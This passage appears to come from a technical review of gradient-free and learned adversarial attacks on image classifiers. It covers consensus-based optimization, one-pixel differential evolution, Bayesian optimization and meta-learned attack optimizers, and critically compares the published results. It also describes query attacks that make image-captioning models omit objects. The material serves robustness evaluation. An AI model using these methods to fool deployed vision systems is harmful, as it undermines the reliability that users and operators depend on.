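The published crossover formula takes a value from the first parent with probability f₁/(f₁ + f₂), where f is fitness. Fitness is negative whenever p is below one half. If two parents had fitness −1 and −3, the fitter one would contribute only 25% of the child and the worse one 75%. The formula is probably a mistake, since the accompanying text refers to selection probabilities, which favour the fitter parent.

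GenAttack needed 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception-v3, and over 2,000 times fewer on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. ZOO is an easy baseline to beat because it would need 536,406 queries to estimate one full gradient for an Inception-v3 image. Ilyas and colleagues report that NES also needs 100 to 1,000 times fewer queries than methods like ZOO, so the savings are not specific to crossover and mutation.

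Alzantot and colleagues also attacked defences with non-differentiable or randomized preprocessing. They overstate the limits of attacks that estimate gradients when they argue that these cannot be applied directly to non-differentiable preprocessing, since SPSA is such an attack and it defeated JPEG compression.

### Consensus-based optimization

Consensus-based optimization (CBO) moves a group of candidates, called particles, towards a weighted average of their positions. If particle n is at xₙ and has loss L(xₙ), the consensus point is

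c = Σ xₙ exp(αL(xₙ)) / Σ exp(αL(xₙ))

A larger α gives the best particles more weight. Suppose that three particles have changed one pixel by −0.04, 0 and 0.04, with losses of −2, −3 and −1. The consensus point is at 0.017 for α = 1 and 0.039 for α = 5. Each particle then moves according to

xₙ ← xₙ − τ(xₙ − c) + √τ · σ · (xₙ − c) · noise

and the attack projects it back into the ball. Roith and colleagues set τ = 1.3 and σ = 1. With c at 0.017, the particle at −0.04 jumps past it to 0.034, plus noise with a standard deviation of about 0.065. A particle at 0.02 would receive noise of less than 0.004. Particles far from the consensus therefore explore widely, while those close to it settle.

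#### A link to gradient ascent

In the consensus hopping variant, every particle jumps to the consensus point and then receives noise of a fixed size. Roith and colleagues proved that, for a smooth loss and infinitely many Gaussian samples, a suitably scaled step of either consensus hopping or NES equals a gradient step of size τ plus an error of order τ^(3/2). With shrinking steps, both methods approach stationary points.

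NES smooths the loss by averaging it over nearby points, while consensus hopping uses (1/α) log of the average of exp(αL), which gives more weight to higher losses. If half of the nearby points have a loss of 0 and half have a loss of 2, the smoothed loss is 1 for NES and 1.43 for consensus hopping with α = 1. The choice of smoothing made little difference in the experiments. On targeted CIFAR-10 attacks, NES averaged 1,823 queries and consensus hopping averaged 1,833.

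The theorem does not cover finite samples or the original CBO, whose particles remain spread out between steps. On a two-dimensional test function with many peaks and valleys, CBO found the global optimum while NES and consensus hopping stopped at a local one.

#### Fewer queries on easy attacks

The following are average queries for successful targeted attacks on undefended networks at ε = 0.05:

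| Network | CBO | NES | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 494 | 1,823 | 840 (diagonal) |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 14,478 | 10,164 | 6,662 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6,321 | 5,931 | Not reported |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 3,591 | 4,662 | Not reported |

All three attacks in the first row succeeded on every image, so CBO saved queries without finding more errors. Part of the saving may come from CBO's smaller batches. NES used 51 queries per step and took about 36 steps, while CBO re-evaluated only ten of its 50 particles at a time and took about 49 steps. Roith and colleagues don't report a version of NES with smaller samples, which would have noisier gradients but could take more steps for the same number of queries.

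The order reversed on Inception, where CBO also failed on 3.5% of images, compared with 1.7% for NES and none for CMA-ES. The CMA-ES figures come from Meunier and colleagues' paper, not from a new run on the same images. CBO still used fewer queries than NES on VGG-16, and its median query count was also lower on ResNet-50, at 3,730 compared with 5,305. On ImageNet, CBO often needed few queries but used very many on its hardest images.

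Roith and colleagues suggest that averaging may explain some of those slow attacks. The consensus point always lies inside the ball, while successful targeted perturbations may exist only near its edge. For example, if one particle raises a pixel by ε and another lowers it by ε, their equally weighted average leaves the pixel unchanged.

CBO's lead in untargeted attacks is probably due largely to its starting points. On VGG-16, its median was ten queries, which is a single batch, so a random starting particle had probably already fooled the network on at least half of the images. NES started from the original image and had a median of 154 queries, or three steps. A fairer test of the optimizers would give NES the same random starts.

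Roith and colleagues ran only one test on a robust network that helps judge whether CBO finds errors white-box attacks miss. On the MNIST challenge, CBO left 88.53% accuracy after a million queries per image. That makes it stronger than PGD, which is listed at 89.62%, but weaker than Square Attack and the best white-box attack (88.0%).

### Does the search space matter more than the optimizer?

An ImageNet perturbation has at least 150,000 values, too many for most population searches. Attackers therefore optimize a smaller representation, such as a 50 × 50 grid of coloured tiles, and enlarge it to cover the image. Tiled patterns are also effective against undefended networks, which Meunier and colleagues found were often fooled by a single random one. When Qiu and colleagues compared the three strategies using a 32 × 32 grid, the median untargeted attack on VGG-16 took three queries with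 each.

Roith and colleagues tried three descriptions with the same optimizers. The table gives failure rates for untargeted attacks on Inception V3:

| Search space | NES | CBO | Another attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resolution grid, L-infinity limit | 1.6% | 1.5% | CMA-ES, 0.8% |
| Positions and sizes of 50 squares, L-infinity limit | 29.6% | 20.9% | Square Attack, 0.3% |
| Strengths of low-frequency cosine waves, L2 limit | 31.3% | 80.4% | SimBA-DCT, 2.2% |

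With the same L-infinity limit, moving from the grid to the squares raised the failure rate by about 20 points or more for both optimizers. Changing the optimizer in those two rows changed the rate by at most nine points. The squares did badly partly because their colours were fixed from the start, so the search could move or resize a square but not reverse its effect.

Roith and colleagues then used CBO to search the whole image, with random squares as its noise, and failures fell from 20.9% to 1.2%. The consensus still helped, because the attack used more queries when the particles did not interact. However, unless α was large, averaging several square patterns produced squares fainter than the limit allowed.

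The optimizer mattered much more with the cosine waves, where NES failed on 31.3% of images and CBO on 80.4%. Changing one wave at a time reduced CBO's failures to 40.9%. SimBA-DCT also changes one wave at a time, trying to add it first and then to subtract it if adding doesn't help. When Roith and colleagues reran its published code, it failed on 13.1% of images instead of 2.2%, and its average L2 distance was 4.6, above the limit of 3 for the other attacks. These results show that the kind of change an attack tries can matter as much as how it chooses among candidates, but they don't show which matters more in general.

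A smaller search space can also make the search miss adversarial examples. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, CMA-ES succeeded on 30.4% of images with a 10 × 10 grid and 40.2% with either a 20 × 20 grid or the full 32 × 32 resolution. The 10 × 10 grid took an average of 363 queries, compared with 2,311 at full resolution. On Inception, restricting diagonal CMA-ES to the corners of the L-infinity ball cut the median number of queries for untargeted attacks from 191 to 38, but lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 94.0% to 64.2%.

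### Changing a single pixel

When an attacker may change only one pixel, but by any amount, the main difficulty is choosing which pixel to change. Pixel positions are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to position. It does have a gradient with respect to each pixel's colour, but that gradient can poorly predict the effect of a change across the full brightness range.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used differential evolution for this search. Each candidate is five numbers, two for the position and three for the colour. The attack keeps 400 candidates and creates a child for each one from three others, chosen at random:

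child = a + 0.5(b − c)

The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, but the standard method uses a minus sign. For example, let a = (10, 12, 200, 40, 30), b = (14, 8, 180, 90, 30) and c = (12, 10, 220, 50, 70). Half of b − c is (1, −1, −20, 20, −20). Adding this to a gives a child that changes the pixel at (11, 11) to the colour (180, 60, 10).

The child replaces its parent if it scores better, and the attack repeats this for up to 100 generations. Moves are large while the candidates are spread out and get smaller as the candidates gather. Because each child competes only with its own parent, groups of candidates can survive around several promising pixels at once.

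On the standard CIFAR-10 test set, the attack fooled three undefended networks on 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% of correctly classified images. Success rates of 64% to 73% come from a version of the dataset with extra distortions, in tests that included images the networks had already misclassified. In those tests, differential evolution succeeded 63.5% of the time on VGG-16, compared with 15.6% for random search. But Su and colleagues give random search's budget both as 80,000 evaluations and as 100 random changes per image. If the smaller figure is right, the comparison was very unequal.

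Roith and colleagues repeated the one-pixel attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, allowing 10,000 queries for Inception and VGG-16 and 40,000 for AlexNet:

| Attack | Inception V3 | VGG-16 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 7.5% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Differential evolution | 7.1% | 11.1% | 15.4% |
| (1+1)-ES with Cauchy noise | 4.3% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| NES | 2.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% |

CBO and differential evolution differed by at most four images in a thousand. NES did much worse, as one would expect of a method that follows slopes. If it used its usual σ of 0.001 on positions scaled from 0 to 1, its samples moved by about a fifth of a pixel on an image 224 pixels wide. Most of them would have landed on the same pixel and provided no information about other pixels.

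This advantage doesn't carry over to dense changes. Meunier and colleagues found that in untargeted attacks on Inception with a 50 × 50 grid, differential evolution succeeded on 76.0% of images and CMA-ES on 99.2%.

A one-pixel attack doesn't always need a population either. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions. If each colour channel is either fully on or fully off, there are eight colours, so an attacker could try every combination of position and colour in 8,192 queries. Su and colleagues' attack averaged between 12,400 and 20,000 queries on the modified CIFAR-10 images. The exhaustive search could miss a colour in between, but it would test every target class at once. With five pixels there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ combinations, so a population search is a more natural choice.

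A large change to one pixel lies outside a small L-infinity ball, so one-pixel errors don't count as errors that standard PGD missed. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) points out that a network may be vulnerable to one kind of change and not the other. The relevant white-box baseline is a sparse attack such as σ-zero, but Roith and colleagues did not include one in their one-pixel tests.

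## When is Bayesian optimization worth its cost?

Most gradient-free attacks make little use of the results of earlier queries. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to every loss seen so far and uses it to choose the next perturbation. This takes far more computation per query, but the attack often fools an undefended network within a few dozen queries. Other methods match or outperform it when the attacker can make thousands of queries. The main studies did not run white-box PGD on the same images, so they can't show whether Bayesian optimization finds errors that PGD misses.

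### Choosing the next query

The model is usually a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown losses at any set of perturbations as jointly normal. A kernel k(δ, δ′) sets the covariance between the losses at two perturbations. It shrinks with distance, so nearby perturbations should have similar losses. After T queries with losses y, the model predicts the loss at a new perturbation δ with

mean μ(δ) = k(δ)ᵀK⁻¹y

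variance σ²(δ) = k(δ, δ) − k(δ)ᵀK⁻¹k(δ)

K is the T × T matrix of covariances between the perturbations already tried, and k(δ) lists their covariances with δ.

An acquisition function turns these predictions into a score, and the attack queries the perturbation with the highest score. *BayesOpt Adversarial Attack* (Ru, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) used the upper confidence bound, μ(δ) + βσ(δ), with β = 2. The first term favours perturbations with a high predicted loss, and the second unexplored ones. Another common choice, expected improvement, is the average amount by which the new loss would exceed the best so far, counting any shortfall as zero.

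Suppose that one pixel may change by up to two brightness levels in either direction, and that the kernel is exp(−d²/2) for two changes d levels apart. The attack has tried changes of 0 and 1, with losses of −1 and 1, on a scale where 0 is the loss expected in advance. Its predictions for four other changes are:

| Change | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Score μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.32 | 0.99 | 1.66 |
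| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 1.42 | 0.39 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 2.68 |

The predicted loss is higher at 1.5 than at 2, but the attack queries 2 because the loss there is less certain. If the query returns 0.8, the updated model has little uncertainty between 1 and 2, and no score there exceeds 1.5. The highest score is then 1.63, at −2, so the attack tries the opposite direction next.

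### Why images are a poor fit

With many pixels, a few hundred queries leave almost all of the search space unexplored. A grid with three values per pixel has 9 points for two pixels and more than 59,000 for ten. More pixels also make it harder to find the highest acquisition score. Ru and colleagues note that Bayesian optimization usually handles no more than about 20 dimensions. Computing K⁻¹ from scratch takes on the order of T³ operations, so it takes about 125,000 times as much work after 10,000 queries as after 200.

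*GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) measured the effect of dimension in attacks on undefended networks, searching over 784 values for MNIST and 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Standard Bayesian optimization needed an average of 1,589 queries on MNIST and 2,563 on CIFAR-10, only about 20% fewer than random search.

Most Bayesian attacks therefore search a low-resolution grid, as many evolution strategies do. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla et al., 2019) searched over 48 to 972 values per ImageNet image, compared with 268,203 in a full Inception v3 input. A perturbation of 18 × 18 cells in each colour channel covers a 224 × 224 image with flat blocks about 12 pixels wide.

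This rules out every perturbation that varies within a block, including single-pixel changes and fine textures. For example, suppose four pixels in one block have slopes of 3, −2, 1 and −1, and ε is 0.1. PGD can move each pixel in the direction of its own slope, for a predicted gain of 0.7, but applying the same change to all four pixels has a predicted gain of only 0.1. Ru and colleagues enlarged their perturbations by bilinear interpolation, which also rules out sharp edges between blocks.

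The right resolution is hard to know in advance. On MNIST, Shukla and colleagues had less success searching over all 784 values than over a smaller number, but nine values were too few. Ru and colleagues found that the best resolution varied between images, so one version of their attack chooses it during the run. Every 40 queries, it fits a Gaussian process at each candidate resolution and keeps the one that makes the observed losses most likely. Another version splits the values into groups and assumes that the loss is a sum of functions, one per group. With 588 values in 12 groups, each function has only 49 inputs.

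Suwandi and Yin kept the full search space but explored only near the current point. A Gaussian process also predicts the gradient, so their attack, GRAPE, uses five queries to make that prediction more certain. It then moves in the direction with the largest expected slope, given that the loss rises. If the predicted slope is 2 ± 1 in one direction and 0.2 ± 0.1 in another, both have a 97.7% chance of raising the loss, but the expected slopes given a rise are about 2.1 and 0.21, so GRAPE would choose the first. GRAPE needed 216 queries on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10. These were easy targets, since the CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 0.2 was more than six times the usual 8/255. Suwandi and Yin also didn't compare GRAPE with Square Attack.

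### Savings at small budgets

Shukla and colleagues attacked 10,000 ImageNet images on three undefended networks, with ε = 0.05 and at most 200 queries per image. The query counts are averages over successful attacks:

| Attack | ResNet-50 success | Queries | Inception v3 success | Queries | VGG-16 success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 15.2% | 152 | 20.3% | 152 | 16.4% | 152 |
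| Bandit attack | 56.6% | 44 | 66.4% | 40 | 62.1% | 45 |
| Parsimonious attack | 72.3% | 79 | 70.8% | 80 | 60.2% | 84 |
| Bayesian attack | 74.2% | 17 | 81.6% | 13 | 63.0% | 22 |

The claimed reduction in queries of up to 80% matches the comparison with the parsimonious attack. Compared with the bandit attack, the reduction is 51% to 68%. These figures come from averages that leave out the 200 queries spent on each failure. With failures included, the Bayesian attack used 32% to 59% fewer queries than the parsimonious attack.

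It is also unclear how much the Gaussian process contributed. The attack starts with five random perturbations, and its successes took a median of six queries on each of the three networks. At least half of them therefore came by the first query that the Gaussian process chose, when it had only five losses to learn from. Random tiled patterns often fool undefended networks without any search, as the experiments with evolution strategies showed.

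Targeted attacks are a better test because random patterns rarely produce a chosen label. Ru and colleagues made 450 attempts each on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per attempt, and 50 on ImageNet, with 2,000 queries. All the networks were undefended. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries for successful attacks in brackets:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
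|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, grouped values | 97% (46) | 87% (154) | 60% (1,247) |
| Bayesian, learned resolution | 98% (75) | 87% (159) | 32% (922) |
| Bayesian, standard | 82% (42) | 72% (141) | 16% (1,113) |
| GenAttack | 92% (146) | 68% (246) | 12% (1,354) |
| AutoZOOM | 99% (229) | 38% (102) | 2% (1,451) |

The design of the model clearly matters here. On ImageNet, grouping the values raised successes from 8 to 30 out of 50 (60%). GenAttack needed 4,711 queries to reach the same success rate. AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients, was at a disadvantage because it is designed to keep the L2 distance small, while Ru and colleagues counted a success only if it met an L-infinity limit.

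### Attacks that see only the predicted class

Some systems return only a label, without scores. For these, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Low Query Budget Regimes* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) gives a perturbation a value of 0 if it changes the label and −1 if it does not. Every query before the first success therefore has a value of −1. The predicted values are then nearly the same for every candidate and only the uncertainty differs, so the attack keeps trying patterns unlike those it has already tried.

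With at most 1,000 queries per image and an L-infinity limit of 0.05, a Bayesian optimization attack fooled a ResNet-50 on 67.5% of ImageNet images, using 46 queries on average when it succeeded. Sign-OPT, an earlier label-only attack, fooled it on 10.3% of images and used 660 queries on average when it succeeded.

The choice of search space explains part of that advantage. For L2 limits, Shukla and colleagues searched combinations of low-frequency waves, and they also ran Sign-OPT in a similar space. Restricting Sign-OPT this way closed 54% to 90% of the gap between it and the Bayesian attack at the largest limit, 20, depending on the network, but only 0% to 38% at a limit of 5. The Gaussian process does little more than spread the queries out, so the most informative baseline would be random combinations of the same waves, which they did not report.

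### Starting from another network's loss

A standard Gaussian process starts with the same predicted loss everywhere. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, start instead from the loss f′ of a surrogate network that the attacker can fully inspect. The predicted mean becomes

μ(δ) = f′(δ) + k(δ)ᵀK⁻¹(y − y′)

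where y′ lists the surrogate's losses at the perturbations already tried. The Gaussian process now has to learn only the difference between the two networks.

Cheng and colleagues proved a bound on the regret R_T, which adds up how far each of T queries falls short of the highest possible loss f:

R_T ≤ ‖f − f′‖ · √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + s⁻²))

The norm measures how large and irregular a function is under the kernel, γ_T is an upper limit on how much T queries can reveal, and s² is a noise variance assumed in the model. Without a surrogate, the first factor is ‖f‖, so the surrogate improves the bound only if f − f′ has a smaller norm than f. This is hard to achieve in high dimensions. Even if both losses are linear and equally steep, the cosine between their gradients must exceed 0.5 for the surrogate to help.

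Their remedy is to multiply the surrogate's loss by a weight λ. If the cosine is 0.4, the first factor is 10% larger with λ = 1 than without the surrogate, but 8% smaller with λ = 0.4. The best λ depends on the unknown loss, so the attack picks the value that makes the observed losses most likely.

The bound is more useful for explaining λ than for predicting success. If the queries are so far apart that the kernel treats them as unrelated, γ_T grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the average regret stays at 2‖f − f′‖ however many queries the attack makes.

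In the experiments, every attack had 1,000 queries per image, and the networks were undefended:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Queries | ImageNet, Inception v3 | Queries | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 94.2% | 206 | 76.8% | 194 | 71.0% | 188 |
| Bayesian, no surrogate | 99.6% | 83 | 89.2% | 169 | 77.5% | 219 |
| Surrogate, λ = 1 | 99.9% | 16 | 60.8% | 186 | 43.9% | 223 |
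| Surrogate, adaptive λ | 100% | 15 | 91.4% | 115 | 83.6% | 189 |

On ImageNet, using the surrogate at full strength did much worse than using no surrogate, which is consistent with the theory. After five steps, the adaptive weight averaged about 0.4 on ImageNet and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Searching at low resolution helped at least as much as the surrogate. On Inception, it raised the success rate without a surrogate from 89.2% to 94.1%. Adding the surrogate then raised the rate only to 94.4%, though it cut average queries from 104 to 81.

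The method may be more useful on large models, where each query is slow or expensive. Cheng and colleagues tried to make three image-captioning models from 2023 leave the main object out of their captions for 120 pictures. On InstructBLIP, the surrogate raised the success rate from 68.3% to 95.8% and cut the average number of queries from 96 to 13.

### Larger budgets and white-box attacks

Above 1,000 queries, both the bandit and parsimonious attacks beat Shukla and colleagues' first Bayesian attack. Their label-only attack also seems to gain little from a long run. Its successes on ResNet-50 took 46 queries on average, so at most a tenth of them can have taken more than 460. They acknowledge that older label-only attacks can come close to its success rate with 50,000 to 100,000 queries. Ru and colleagues recommend their method only when the money, time or risk of detection involved in querying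 far outweighs the attack's own computation.

The best evidence on robust networks comes from Cheng and colleagues, who attacked three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Within 1,000 queries, Square Attack succeeded on 12% to 15% of images, Bayesian optimization without a surrogate on 20% to 26%, and the adaptive version on 27% to 36%. So the Gaussian process also helps on harder targets, at least within 1,000 queries. But AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000 queries, and Cheng and colleagues did not run PGD on these networks.

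There is also little reason to expect the strongest of these methods to find errors that PGD misses. Cheng and colleagues' attack uses 50 steps of PGD to maximize its acquisition function, which includes the surrogate's loss. An evaluator with white-box access can run PGD on the real loss instead. Suwandi and Yin proved that GRAPE's direction approaches the true gradient direction as its uncertainty vanishes, so GRAPE largely approximates gradient steps with fewer queries.

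A Gaussian process can also map many errors instead of stopping at the first. *ATLAS-AL* (Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry, 2026) searches the inputs of an image generator for pictures of one class that a classifier assigns to another. Its method, ATLAS, divides its queries between the predicted boundary of the adversarial region and its interior. With 650 queries on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, ATLAS found an average of 203 adversarial images per pair of classes. SignHunter found 306, but they were much more tightly clustered. ATLAS's images are new pictures rather than small changes to a given photograph, so PGD within an Lp ball could not have found them. They can still help explain a model's mistakes. When ATLAS looked for stingrays that a classifier would label as great white sharks, every image it found showed open ocean, which suggests the classifier relied on the background.

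## Can an attack optimizer be learned?

Every attack described so far uses an update rule that researchers designed by hand. Researchers have also trained small neural networks to choose an attack's steps, and written programs that search over combinations of existing attacks. On adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, a learned update rule finds more errors than a hand-written one with the same starting points and number of gradient computations, by about 0.1% of the test images. Automated search over losses, settings and changes to the network has found far more errors, mostly on defences that hide their gradients, add randomness or try to detect attacks.

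### A recurrent network as the optimizer

Attacking a test set means solving thousands of similar problems, with the same loss and often the same classifier. Learning to optimize exploits this similarity by training the optimizer on a sample of the problems. A recurrent network m, which carries a memory h from one step to the next, takes the place of PGD's sign function:

(sₜ, hₜ₊₁) = m(gₜ, hₜ)

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sₜ)

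Here gₜ is the gradient of the loss at the current image and sₜ is the direction that the network returns. Training runs the attack for T steps, then adjusts the network's weights φ to maximize

J(φ) = average over images and classifiers of Σₜ wₜ L(x + δₜ, y)

where the numbers wₜ set how much the loss at each step counts. After training, φ stays fixed and the attack needs one gradient per step, as PGD does.

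The optimizer can be very small because it handles each pixel value separately, using the same weights but a separate memory. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) used ten memory units per pixel value and only 120 weights:

new h = tanh(Ug + Wh)

step = tanh(V · new h)

(The published formula computes the step from the old memory. That memory starts at zero, so the first step would do nothing, which is probably a slip in the notation.)

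Suppose there is one memory unit, with U = 1, W = 0.8 and V = 0.05. A gradient of 1 sets the memory to 0.76 and moves the pixel by 0.038. If the next gradient is −0.2, the memory falls to 0.39 and the pixel still rises, by 0.019. PGD would have reversed direction, so these weights behave like momentum. If W were zero and U very large, the memory would always be close to +1 or −1, and every step would have the same size and follow the sign of the gradient, as in PGD. Training can therefore produce rules like either of these, or something in between.

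### Why the training is difficult

Projection can remove the training signal. Suppose ε is 0.1, a pixel has already changed by 0.08, and the optimizer adds 0.04. The total change would be 0.12, so the projection clips it to 0.1. A slightly larger or smaller step would also have ended at 0.1, so the derivative of the projection is zero and the optimizer can't learn from later losses how to improve that step. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by treating the derivative as 1 during training, although the attack itself still projects.

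Long runs can also make gradients explode or vanish, because the effect of an early step on a late loss is a product of one factor for each step in between. If every factor is 1.1, the product is 2.6 after ten steps but almost 14,000 after 100. If every factor is 0.9, it is 0.35 after ten steps and less than 0.00003 after 100. Xiong and Hsieh avoided exploding gradients by training on only ten steps.

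Training on short runs, however, biases an optimizer toward raising the loss quickly. With more iterations, APGD raises the loss more slowly at first but reaches a higher final value. Training only on ten-step runs does not reward this strategy.

The weights wₜ involve a similar choice. Counting only the final loss matches the attacker's goal, but Xiong and Hsieh got better results by also counting earlier losses. They gave step t a weight of t, so the last of ten steps gets 18% of the total weight. They also removed biases, the constant terms that neural networks usually add, from the optimizer. With a bias, the optimizer would keep moving the image even after the gradient reached zero at a maximum.

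### Training the optimizer together with the classifier

To improve the inner maximization in adversarial training, Xiong and Hsieh ran a learned optimizer for ten steps on each batch of images. They updated the optimizer's weights to raise the loss and the classifier's weights to lower it, so the optimizer kept adapting to the current classifier. They tried this with standard adversarial training and with TRADES.

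The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of their white-box attacks, which included 100 steps of PGD and 100 of the Carlini and Wagner attack:

| Dataset and network | Training objective | Trained with PGD | Trained with learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | Standard | 94.28% | 95.51% |
| MNIST, small network | TRADES | 95.50% | 95.80% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Standard | 40.75% | 42.89% |
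| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | TRADES | 45.94% | 47.23% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Standard | 45.13% | 45.98% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | TRADES | 52.68% | 54.11% |

The learned optimizer improved robust accuracy in every row, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. It roughly doubled the training time, but Xiong and Hsieh did not compare it with PGD training with twice as many steps. They also didn't run AutoAttack, which came out the same year. This matters because apparent robustness to PGD can disappear under another attack, as most of the SOAR defence's did under targeted APGD. In the last row, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 85.89% to 84.21%, so that network may have traded some ordinary accuracy for robustness.

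Some of the benefit may come from better step sizes rather than better directions. In a preliminary experiment on MNIST, Xiong and Hsieh kept PGD's direction but chose each step size with a line search, which tries smaller and smaller steps until one raises the loss enough. Training with this attack increased accuracy against it from 86.09% to 88.00%. They considered the line search too slow for regular use.

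As an attack, the learned optimizer is mainly faster than PGD, reaching about the same accuracy with fewer gradients. On the VGG-16 with standard adversarial training, ten steps of PGD left 42.32% accuracy and ten learned steps left 41.07%. Accuracy fell to 40.75% after 100 steps of PGD and to 40.70% after 40 learned steps. PGD used a fixed step size of ε/4 throughout.

### Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack

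Yang and colleagues trained an optimizer specifically to evaluate defences. They used a two-layer recurrent network with 20 memory units per layer. To stabilize training, they added a penalty for straying from PGD's direction:

penalty = 0.1 × ‖sₜ − sign(gₜ)‖²

If the gradient at a pixel is positive, the optimizer incurs a penalty of 0.009 for returning 0.7 instead of 1, and 0.4 for returning −1. It can therefore shorten a step with little penalty, but reversing one has to improve the attack enough to offset the 0.4. With this penalty, training converged faster and led to a stronger attack.

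#### Preparing for unseen defences

An optimizer trained on one defence may pick up habits that don't work on others. Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack (MAMA) therefore trains on four defences and, at each iteration, holds one of them out:

1. Attack the other three defences and compute the objective J, including the penalty.
2. Make a trial update of the optimizer's weights, φ′ = φ + β∇J, using those three defences.
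3. Attack the held-out defence with the trial weights φ′.
4. Update the real weights φ to improve both results.

For a small β, the result on the held-out defence is approximately

J_held-out(φ) + β ∇J_three(φ) · ∇J_held-out(φ)

The second term is large when the same change to the optimizer improves attacks on both the three defences and the held-out one. Training therefore favours weights for which learning to attack some defences also helps against another. In practice the effect was tiny. Holding one defence out during training lowered accuracy on four unseen defences by 0.04 to 0.07 points more than training on the four training defences together.

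#### How much the learned steps add

Yang and colleagues compared attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 defences, all of which use adversarial training. MAMA also used the output-diversified starting points described earlier, which shift the image in a random direction in logit space. Averaging the published accuracies gives:

| Attack | Model evaluations per image | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 2,000 | 56.28% |
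| APGD, DLR loss | 2,000 | 55.02% |
| PGD, margin loss | 2,000 | 54.76% |
| Diversified starts with hand-written steps | 2,000 | 53.43% |
| AutoAttack | 7,400 | 53.41% |
| Diversified starts with learned steps (MAMA) | 2,000 | 53.31% |

With equal compute, MAMA lowered accuracy by 1.45 points more than PGD with the margin loss and by 1.70 more than APGD. But diversified starts with hand-written steps gained 1.33 of those 1.45 points over PGD, and the learned steps added only the other 0.12, or about 12 images out of 10,000. The learned steps helped on all 12 defences, by 0.05 to 0.18 points, so the effect is small but probably real. MAMA also slightly outperformed AutoAttack with just over a quarter of the evaluations, although that count excludes training the optimizer.

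Yang and colleagues also tested the learned update inside APGD, training a separate optimizer for each of four defences. With 100 steps and the DLR loss, the learned update lowered accuracy by 0.10 to 0.33 points more than APGD's usual update. This improvement is smaller than APGD's gain of one to two points over well-tuned PGD.

The evidence on unseen defences is mixed. In the large comparison, the learned steps gained as much on the eight defences not used to train MAMA as on the four that were. In a smaller experiment with 20 steps, they barely improved on PGD. One defence kept 56.77% accuracy under PGD, 56.63% under an optimizer trained on that defence, and 56.74% under MAMA trained on others. On another, MAMA and PGD were within 0.01 points of each other. These comparisons assume that both tests used the margin loss, since the paper gives the same step count and step size for each. MAMA's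 results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were within 0.05 points of AutoAttack's, but without a comparison using the same starting points, they are weak evidence about the learned steps.

Some later work learns the starting point rather than the update rule. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) trains an initial perturbation on a surrogate network, then runs a standard iterative attack from there. It avoids backpropagating through its full inner optimization, which would take too much computation and memory. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) keeps a hand-written rule with shrinking steps and notes that the attacks it reviews on image-text models still use PGD. *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) borrows the idea of held-out models from meta-learning but, despite its name, trains no optimizer.

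### Learning the patches of Square Attack

Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule chosen by hand. In *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021) trained two small networks to choose the size and colour of each square. They left the rest of the attack unchanged, including the random positions.

The size network receives the fraction of the query budget already used and a running average of recent successes:

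new R = γ · old R + (1 − γ) · r / 0.25

where r is 1 if the last square improved the loss and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, for example, a failure lowers R from 1 to 0.9 and a success raises it to 1.3. The colour network scores each of the eight possible combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels, using the recent success rate of that colour. Every colour keeps a minimum probability, so the attack never stops trying any of them.

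Training these networks requires gradients from a model that the attacker controls. Backpropagating through a thousand random choices would give an extremely noisy signal, so Yatsura and colleagues trained each choice only to improve the loss at the next query. This is an extremely short horizon, but it worked well enough. For training, they used a single ResNet-18, adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, and runs of 1,000 queries.

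They then attacked 16 other robust CIFAR-10 models without using gradients. The table gives the reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the better of two hand-designed schedules:

| Queries | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

A learned attack therefore saves queries, but it finds few additional errors by the time it reaches AutoAttack's budget of 5,000 queries. It also remains weaker than white-box attacks. One model kept 49.8% accuracy after 5,000 queries, compared with about 43% in its standard evaluation.

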